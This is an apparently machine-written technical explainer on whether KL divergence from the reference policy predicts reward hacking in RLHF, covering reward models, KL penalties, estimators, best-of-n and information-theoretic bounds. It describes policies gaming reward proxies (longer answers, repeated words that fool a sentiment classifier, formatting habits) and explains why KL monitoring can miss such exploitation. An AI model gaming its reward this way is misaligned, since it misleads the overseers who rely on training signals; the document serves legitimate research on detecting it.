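# Does KL divergence from the reference policy predict reward hacking in RLHF?

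## What KL divergence is and why it is expected to signal reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a summary is useful. People compare a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to score well with the second model. The score only approximates what people want, so hard training against it can produce answers that score well without being any better. Checking for this with fresh human judgments is expensive, so developers also track how far the model has moved from its starting point, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many practitioners take a large KL as a sign that the model has begun to exploit errors in the score.

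### The training pipeline

Standard RLHF starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces a policy, which is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

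Next come preferences. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team then trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

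$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal reward, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only gaps enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

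In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each score with a separate value model's prediction and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the value model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. Best-of-n sampling instead draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

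RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no reward model because a program checks the answers.

### KL divergence

The model from which developers measure distance is the reference policy, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. For a given prompt x, the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

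$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To estimate KL divergence, we sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The first answer contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 and the second 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16, so the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. Swapping the policies, so that the average is over the reference policy's samples, gives a different value, 0.51 nats.

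The choice of direction matters for detecting hacking. Because KL is averaged over the trained policy's own responses, it grows much more when the policy produces responses that the reference policy would hardly ever produce than when it stops producing responses that the reference policy did produce. A policy that always gives one fixed answer has a KL of −log p, where p is the probability of that answer under the reference policy. Dropping one of two equally likely answers therefore gives a KL of 0.69 nats, while settling on an answer that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 tries gives a KL of 10 nats.

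The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time. If the log ratio of a 24-token response is 10 nats, each token has become about 1.5 times more likely on (geometric) average, which a reader might not notice in any single word. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates KL from samples. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead uses a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

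### The KL penalty and its optimum

KL is more than a gauge on the dashboard. In the standard recipe it is part of the objective, which rewards a high score and subtracts distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient beta sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. This penalty predates RLHF on language models. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it to KL-control, a technique from control theory. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used KL-control in 2017 to fine-tune sequence-generating models on rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 they applied it to dialogue.

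This objective has an exact solution. Shifting a little probability towards a response gains its reward and costs beta times its log ratio (plus a constant). At the optimum the net gain must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would still help. So r − β log(π/π_ref) is constant across responses, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

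where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over beta. In the two-answer example, a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.455 multiply the odds by 9, which produces exactly the move from 0.5 to 0.9. Halving beta squares the factor to 81, and the favoured answer reaches 0.988 at a KL of 0.63 nats.

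*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that two responses with equal reward keep the same relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of beta. So if a grader gives full marks to both a sound answer and a reward hack, changing the KL penalty doesn't change how likely the hack is relative to the sound answer.

Actual training runs earn less reward than the optimum for their KL. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which brought this recipe to pretrained language models, estimated the best possible reward at each KL for a task with a known reward function. After two million training episodes, its policies still earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies with equal KL can therefore earn different rewards.

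Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. They therefore used a controller that adjusts beta to keep KL near a target. At each step, it computes the relative error (KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies beta by 1 plus one tenth of the result. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, beta rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the error is clipped and beta rises by 2%, the largest change allowed in one step. When KL is below the target, beta falls, which lets the policy move further from the reference. They used targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

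Later practice mostly went back to a small fixed beta. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-learning methods, tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. It applied the KL penalty at each token and the reward model's score only at the end of the response. Runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better with a lower beta, but runs with smaller reward models did not. This fits the idea that the policy can safely move further from the reference when the reward model is better.

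### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Training optimises the proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, the measure of true quality. The gold reward is human judgment or, in synthetic experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model used in place of humans. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy, without a matching gain in gold reward. Overoptimisation is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. A policy can hack without overoptimising, since its gold reward still rises if half of its gain in proxy reward comes from exploiting errors and half from real improvement.

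Neither is the same as overfitting. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the online edition of the textbook, that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimised model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, so the fault lies in what the proxy measures.

Length is a common example. Labelers often prefer the longer of two answers, so the reward model learns to favor length and the policy learns to write more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models did. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred those summaries to human-written ones by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so most of their advantage remained. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024)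 found that their policies trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset wrote longer answers but showed no meaningful improvement over the SFT model after a correction for length.

Hacking can also be much cruder. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the sentiment classifier scored highly.

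### Why distance should track exploitation

KL divergence is expected to signal reward hacking because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Developers train it on responses sampled from the SFT model or a similar model; for InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from supervised policies. This training reduces errors on that kind of response but does little to limit them elsewhere. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, and on unfamiliar responses, many of the highest scores are mistakes. The further the policy moves from the reference policy, the more of its reward should come from such mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for their KL penalty, and Lee and colleagues describe a reward model going "stale" as the policy changes.

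*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the intuition in statistical terms. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, the best fit for the SFT model's responses is generally not the best fit for the trained policy's, even with unlimited data from the SFT model. In a toy example, the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The network ranked pairs of points well at first, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

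Two premises of this argument are weaker than they seem. The first is that the reward model is accurate on outputs typical of the reference policy. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the shortfall is human disagreement, but the reward models could still make errors that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference policy. The second premise is that KL divergence reflects how much the policy has changed in whatever the reward model responds to. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold reward score, and that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially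 within a small KL budget.

Ackermann and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the simple account, in which more distance from the SFT model went with better answers. In an ablation on summarisation, they kept the original reward model but replaced the reference policy with the current policy partway through training, which lets the policy drift further from the SFT model. The win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. This was a single run, and the ordinary penalty may just have been too strong.

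### Four claims about KL

People who rely on KL usually have one of four claims in mind, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The best-supported claim is that KL marks a turning point within one run, with gold reward rising up to some distance and falling beyond it. Gao and colleagues measured such curves, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from the premise that overoptimisation can set in past a certain KL budget. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI systems, objects that the reward and KL curves together do not reveal the decline, and that only a separate gold evaluation does. The objection is fair for a first run, when the location of the peak is unknown, but KL becomes useful as a marker once someone has located the peak in a comparable run.

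A stronger use of KL is to rank different runs, on the assumption that of two policies trained by the same method, the one with the larger KL has hacked more. Lambert reports that researchers do compare KL across runs, but they treat a very large value as a sign of a possible bug or a broken model, which is a less specific diagnosis than hacking. The ranking is most reliable when the runs share a reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty, gold reward depended on KL alone. When they changed the size of the reward model, the whole curve of gold reward against KL shifted, so the same KL no longer corresponded to the same gold reward.

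Comparing different methods is the least supported use of KL, and Gao and colleagues advise against it. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to overoptimise. Picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL of only about 10 nats.

The last claim, that a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, is about an intervention rather than a measurement. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) says that staying near the starting policy keeps responses within the range the reward model can score reliably, which stops the policy from drifting into highly rewarded gibberish. The evidence for this is good for gibberish but weaker for subtler failures. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping would, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Repairing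 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) says that when the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty holds the trained policy to mediocre behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward.

Fluent text does not guarantee that a policy is behaving as intended. At OpenAI, a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of the reward, while training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only coherent, sexually explicit text.

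Many developers have since dropped the penalty, mostly for reasons that have little to do with whether it stops hacking. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, omits the penalty because such models are expected to move far from their starting point. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without a KL penalty in 2026, and argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Developers can still log KL in such runs. Lambert shows one healthy run with beta set to zero, in which the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates.

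## How the KL figure is computed and what else moves it

Training dashboards usually plot KL next to reward, with each point estimated from one batch of responses. In the usual procedure, which Lambert describes, the policy generates a response to each prompt. The log ratio for each response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, and the plotted KL is the average of these log ratios over the batch.

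### Estimators

The log ratio of a sampled response is an unbiased estimate of KL, meaning that its average over many samples is the true value. Single samples are noisy, though, and many are negative, which KL itself never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called this estimate k1 and described two alternatives. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, the three are

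$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

The squared estimator, k2, is never negative, but its average is close to KL only when the two policies are close. The k3 estimator is k1 plus r − 1. Over the policy's own samples, r averages to 1 because that average is the sum of the reference policy's probabilities. So r − 1 averages to zero, and k3 stays unbiased. k3 is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

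In the two-answer example, where training moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the estimators give these values in nats:

| Estimator | If the policy gives the first answer | If it gives the second | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Here k2 is 23% too low, and k3 is no less noisy than k1. k3 did better in Schulman's own test, which used pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and only 1.4 times for k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 had a bias of 25%.

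RLHF runs often reach a KL of several nats, where k3 can fail badly. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varied so much because of negative reviews, which are common under the reference policy but very rare under the trained policy. r is so large for these reviews that a single one can dominate the average. They attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability in computing r. Their test used the ratio for the whole response, whereas training code usually applies k3 to each token and sums the results, which keeps the ratios less extreme.

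They propose a different estimator, which uses a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. At every step a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, yet k1 and k3 use only the probability of the token it happened to pick. The Rao–Blackwellised version sums over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ at each position of the sampled response:

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

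Random variation now comes only from the text that precedes each position. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1, and its standard deviation in the film-review test was 0.11. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, 2025) used it as the penalty when training a Norwegian model and describe the extra computation as negligible.

### Errors in the gradient

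Training with a KL penalty also requires a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. An estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each response and how often each response is sampled, but differentiating a sampled estimate captures only the first effect.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out what happens when each estimator is differentiated as a loss. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the intended penalty adds only noise. In a small simulation, that noise made KL rise. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though its value is biased. Differentiating k3, as common implementations of GRPO do, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This still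 pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but it leads to a different optimum once a reward is added. Applying any of these losses token by token also ignores each token's effect on the KL of later tokens.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, worked reliably. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of beta, and subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every value they tried. Putting k3 in the loss was stable but produced weaker models. With a beta of 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss raised Qwen's scores by a relative 6% on maths tests and 19% on science questions outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and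 4%.

The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference policy. In a low-KL run on maths problems, Tang and Munos found that the k2 and k3 gradients gave similar reward at each KL level. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two policies started far apart, and the k3 gradient barely reduced KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes fixing this with a loss that has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

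These errors make dashboards harder to compare. Two runs with the same nominal beta can have quite different effective penalties, and a rising KL may only mean that the penalty isn't working.

### Conventions that change the number

Some code reports KL per response and some per token. A KL of 0.05 nats per token is 15 nats over a 300-token response. If responses grow to 600 tokens at the same per-token KL, the per-response figure doubles to 30 nats. A per-token average can hide a large change at a single token, since a 10-nat change at one token in 300 adds only about 0.03 nats to the average.

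The direction of the divergence also changes the figure. In code, the direction depends on which model wrote the text and which argument each model's log-probabilities go into. PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes k3, warns that the result is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution being scored. On other text, the function still returns a non-negative number, but that number does not estimate KL in either direction.

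Sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks a token, can cause this mismatch. If the policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 generates answers at a temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared and the first probability rises to 0.988. If the code then scores those answers at a temperature of 1, k1 averages 0.56 nats. That matches neither the true KL of the policy at a temperature of 1, which is 0.37 nats, nor that of the sharpened policy that wrote the answers, which is 0.63 nats.

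Systems that generate text and update the policy in parallel have a similar problem, because the responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Amini and colleagues show how to correct for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy. However, Shah and colleagues point out that these ratios are very noisy for long responses.

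The choice of reference policy can change the figure more than anything else. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of the SFT model. Suppose the two-answer policy's probability of giving one answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the developer resets the reference policy there, and training continues to 0.988. The reported KL is then 0.07 nats, although the policy is 0.63 nats from where it began. PPO also restrains a different KL, between the current policy and a very recent one, which Gao and colleagues distinguish from distance to the initial policy. If the logged figure is this KL, it measures how fast the policy is changing and can stay low throughout a run that ends far from the SFT model.

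### The formula for best-of-n

The formula for the KL of best-of-n needs no sampling, and its derivation is short. Rank all the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner has density $n u^{n-1}$. That density is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy. Under it, log u averages −1/n, so

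$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that best-of-n is roughly like keeping only the top 1/n of responses, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log n. More generally, if a policy draws from the reference policy until a response lands in a chosen set, its KL is minus the log of that set's probability under the reference policy.

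The derivation assumes that no single response has noticeable probability and that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without these assumptions the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. For large n the policy almost always gives the better answer, so its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

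They also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. At n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if no response is more likely than about 1 in 200 million. Long, open-ended answers can easily meet that condition, but one-word and multiple-choice answers do not. Tied scores cause the same problem. If a grader only passes or fails responses and half pass, the KL of best-of-n again levels off at 0.69 nats, however varied the wording.

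Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator for cases where the formula fails. It uses the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n selected, and its estimate never exceeds the formula's value. They conjecture that the estimate is, on average, never below the true KL, and the results of tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with this.

### What a batch can miss

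Even a perfect estimator works only with the responses in the batch. If the policy shows a behaviour once in 10,000 responses, the chance that it appears in a batch of 512 is $1 - 0.9999^{512}$, or about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 responses.

The KL curve would also change little when the behaviour did appear. If its log ratio is 10 nats, meaning the policy has made it about 22,000 times more likely, it contributes 0.001 nats to the true KL and adds about 0.02 nats to the average of the batch in which it appears. In the film-review test of Amini and colleagues, sampling noise over 512 prompts was eight times as large as that increase in the batch average.

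### Harmless changes that raise KL

Many of the changes RLHF is meant to make are to style. Lambert contrasts an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a modern answer to the same question, which has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. Adopting such habits raises KL. If the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a heading and the trained policy always does, with everything else unchanged, the KL is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Always ending with an offer of further help, if the reference policy does so 5% of the time, adds another 3.0 nats when the two habits are independent. The increase is the same whether readers want the headings or only the reward model scores them higher, so KL does not distinguish an improvement in format from a format hack.

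A change in tone can also raise KL. In the film-review test, the 6.76 nats reflected a shift to a positive tone, which was the purpose of the training. Length raises the per-response figure too, and a longer answer may just be more complete.

A policy can also build up a large KL just by lowering its entropy, which means choosing words less randomly. Suppose that at each token the reference policy chooses between two acceptable words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that squares those odds picks the likelier word 84% of the time. It ranks the two words as before and has learned no new behaviour, but its KL is 0.057 nats per token, or 17 nats over 300 such tokens.

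Policies move even when the reward contains nothing to exploit. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) trained versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards drawn at random, regardless of the response. One version began with 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The policy must change a good deal to improve that much, even though a random reward favours no response over any other and so has no errors to exploit.

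KL also depends on how long training has run. Gao and colleagues found that it rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. Within a single run, KL will therefore correlate with anything else that increases during training, including hacking, answer length and real improvement.

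## Theory of what a small KL guarantees

A small KL limits the damage a flawed proxy can have done, though a large KL does not show that there was any damage. If a policy is K nats from the reference policy, the average of any quantity whose extreme values are rare enough can differ between the two policies by at most a fixed multiple of √K. The quantity can be the proxy reward, the gold reward or the difference between them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this bound for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The bound explains why experiments often find that the proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of KL.

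### Deriving the bound

The derivation needs only the fact that KL is never negative. Take any function f of the response and build a new policy by reweighting the reference policy by $e^f$, as in the solution of the KL-penalised objective. The KL of an arbitrary policy π from this reweighted policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}] \;\ge\; 0$$

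Rearranging gives the entropy inequality, which is one half of a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}]$$

Now let g be the quantity of interest and write Δ for the rise in its average from the reference policy to π. Choose f to be t times the deviation of g from its reference average, where t is any positive number. The inequality becomes

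$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g])}\right]$$

The last term depends on how often g takes extreme values under the reference policy. Statisticians call g sub-Gaussian with spread σ if this term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every t. A normal distribution meets the condition exactly, with σ equal to its standard deviation. Any quantity that stays between 0 and b meets it with a σ of b/2. Substituting and dividing by t gives

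$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The same argument applied to −g shows that g cannot fall by more than this. With many prompts, K can be the average KL over prompts, provided σ covers the variation among responses to each prompt.

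In the two-answer example, suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, so σ is 0.5. Moving the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward by 0.40 at a KL of 0.37 nats, where the upper bound on the increase is 0.43.

Mroueh takes the general form of the argument from a 2013 textbook on concentration inequalities by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. Its application to selection also predates RLHF. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) studied analysts who look at their data before deciding which result to report. One of their examples is a scientist who tests 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss. That correlation will tend to shrink in a new sample because it was probably partly luck. They proved that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the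 choice of result and the noise in the estimates. When the analyst picks the highest of m independent normal estimates, I is log m. Using a reward model to pick the best of n responses is much the same kind of selection, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* traces the √K pattern in RLHF back to this work.

### The largest possible gain in proxy reward

For the proxy reward, the bound is a limit on what any optimiser can achieve at a given KL. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot break it. The limit is also close to what simple methods reach. If proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n compares with the bound as follows:

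| n | KL (nats) | Expected gain | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective does slightly better and meets the bound exactly. Reweighting a normal reward distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged, and the KL is K = σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2K) for every β, so no tighter bound holds for all sub-Gaussian rewards.

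Without the condition on extreme values, the bound weakens or disappears. For rewards with somewhat fatter tails, Mroueh's bound gains an extra term proportional to K. If the tails are heavy, there is no ceiling, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

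### The largest possible overestimate

The bound is more informative about reward hacking when g is the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the gold reward on a common scale. The rise in average error is then how much the proxy overstates the gain in gold reward. If the error has a spread of 0.5, this overstatement is at most 1.0 at a KL of 2 nats and 2.0 at 8 nats, because the limit grows with the square root of KL.

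Subtracting the limit from the measured proxy gain gives a guaranteed minimum gain in gold reward. In the best-of-1,000 example, the proxy reward rises by 3.24. With an error spread of 0.5, at most 1.72 of that can be overestimate, so the gold reward must rise by at least 1.52. A developer could in principle calculate this from the proxy reward and the KL, which training already logs, plus an estimate of the error's spread.

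That estimate is the weak point, because the spread in the bound has to cover rare, extreme errors and can be much larger than the standard deviation of the errors in a validation set. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which the reference policy nearly always gives a good output, with gold and proxy rewards of 0, and occasionally gives a bad one, with a gold reward of −1 and a positive proxy reward. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad and that the proxy gives it +1. The error is then 2 on bad outputs and 0 on all others. Its standard deviation is 0.06, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.54.

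The difference between σ and the standard deviation matters once optimisation is strong. A policy that gives only bad outputs has a KL of 6.9 nats and an overestimate of 2.0. The correct σ gives a limit of 2.0, but using the standard deviation instead would give 0.23. A check of 500 responses from the reference policy has a 61% chance of containing no bad output, and the proxy would then look perfect. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that, if ε is the share of bad outputs, finding such errors by labelling the reference policy's own outputs can take on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as sampling from a distribution that also covers strongly optimised policies.

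A proxy is safer if its error never exceeds some fixed amount on any response. Its overestimate then cannot exceed twice that amount at any KL, and Mroueh uses this to bound the gold reward of best-of-n. But few developers could verify such a limit for every possible response.

### Why a ceiling is not a forecast

The bound covers every policy at a given KL, including policies that have never exploited an error. With an error spread of 0.5 and a KL of 8 nats, the proxy may overstate or understate the change in gold reward by up to 2.0, or match it exactly.

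Only a policy optimised for the error itself would reach the ceiling, and training optimises the whole proxy reward. If proxy reward and error are jointly normal under the reference policy, with correlation ρ, the optimal policy for the proxy has an overestimate of

$$\rho\,\sigma_{\text{error}}\sqrt{2K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, an error spread of 0.5 produces an overestimate of 1.0 at 8 nats, half the ceiling. With zero correlation there is no overestimate, and with a negative correlation the proxy understates the improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, in which the proxy adds the same constant to every gold reward. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by it cannot lower the expected gold reward. The ceiling is zero in this case because the error has no spread.

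So a small KL can rule out a large overestimate, but a large KL doesn't show that there is one. The KL also has to be quite small for the bound to be useful. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer contains a false claim, σ is at most 0.5, so the share of answers with the property can rise by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, which RLHF runs often exceed, it is 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

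Mroueh also tries to explain the fall in gold reward that experiments find. The argument assumes that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to KL as the policy optimised for the gold reward moves away from the reference policy. Under that assumption, the upper limit on the gain in gold reward contains a term that lowers it. This is a coherent account of what a decline would look like, but the square-root bound does not imply the assumed growth in overestimation.

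### Independent noise never produces a peak

Errors that are pure noise show how far a ceiling can be from a forecast. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed under the reference policy. Among responses with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

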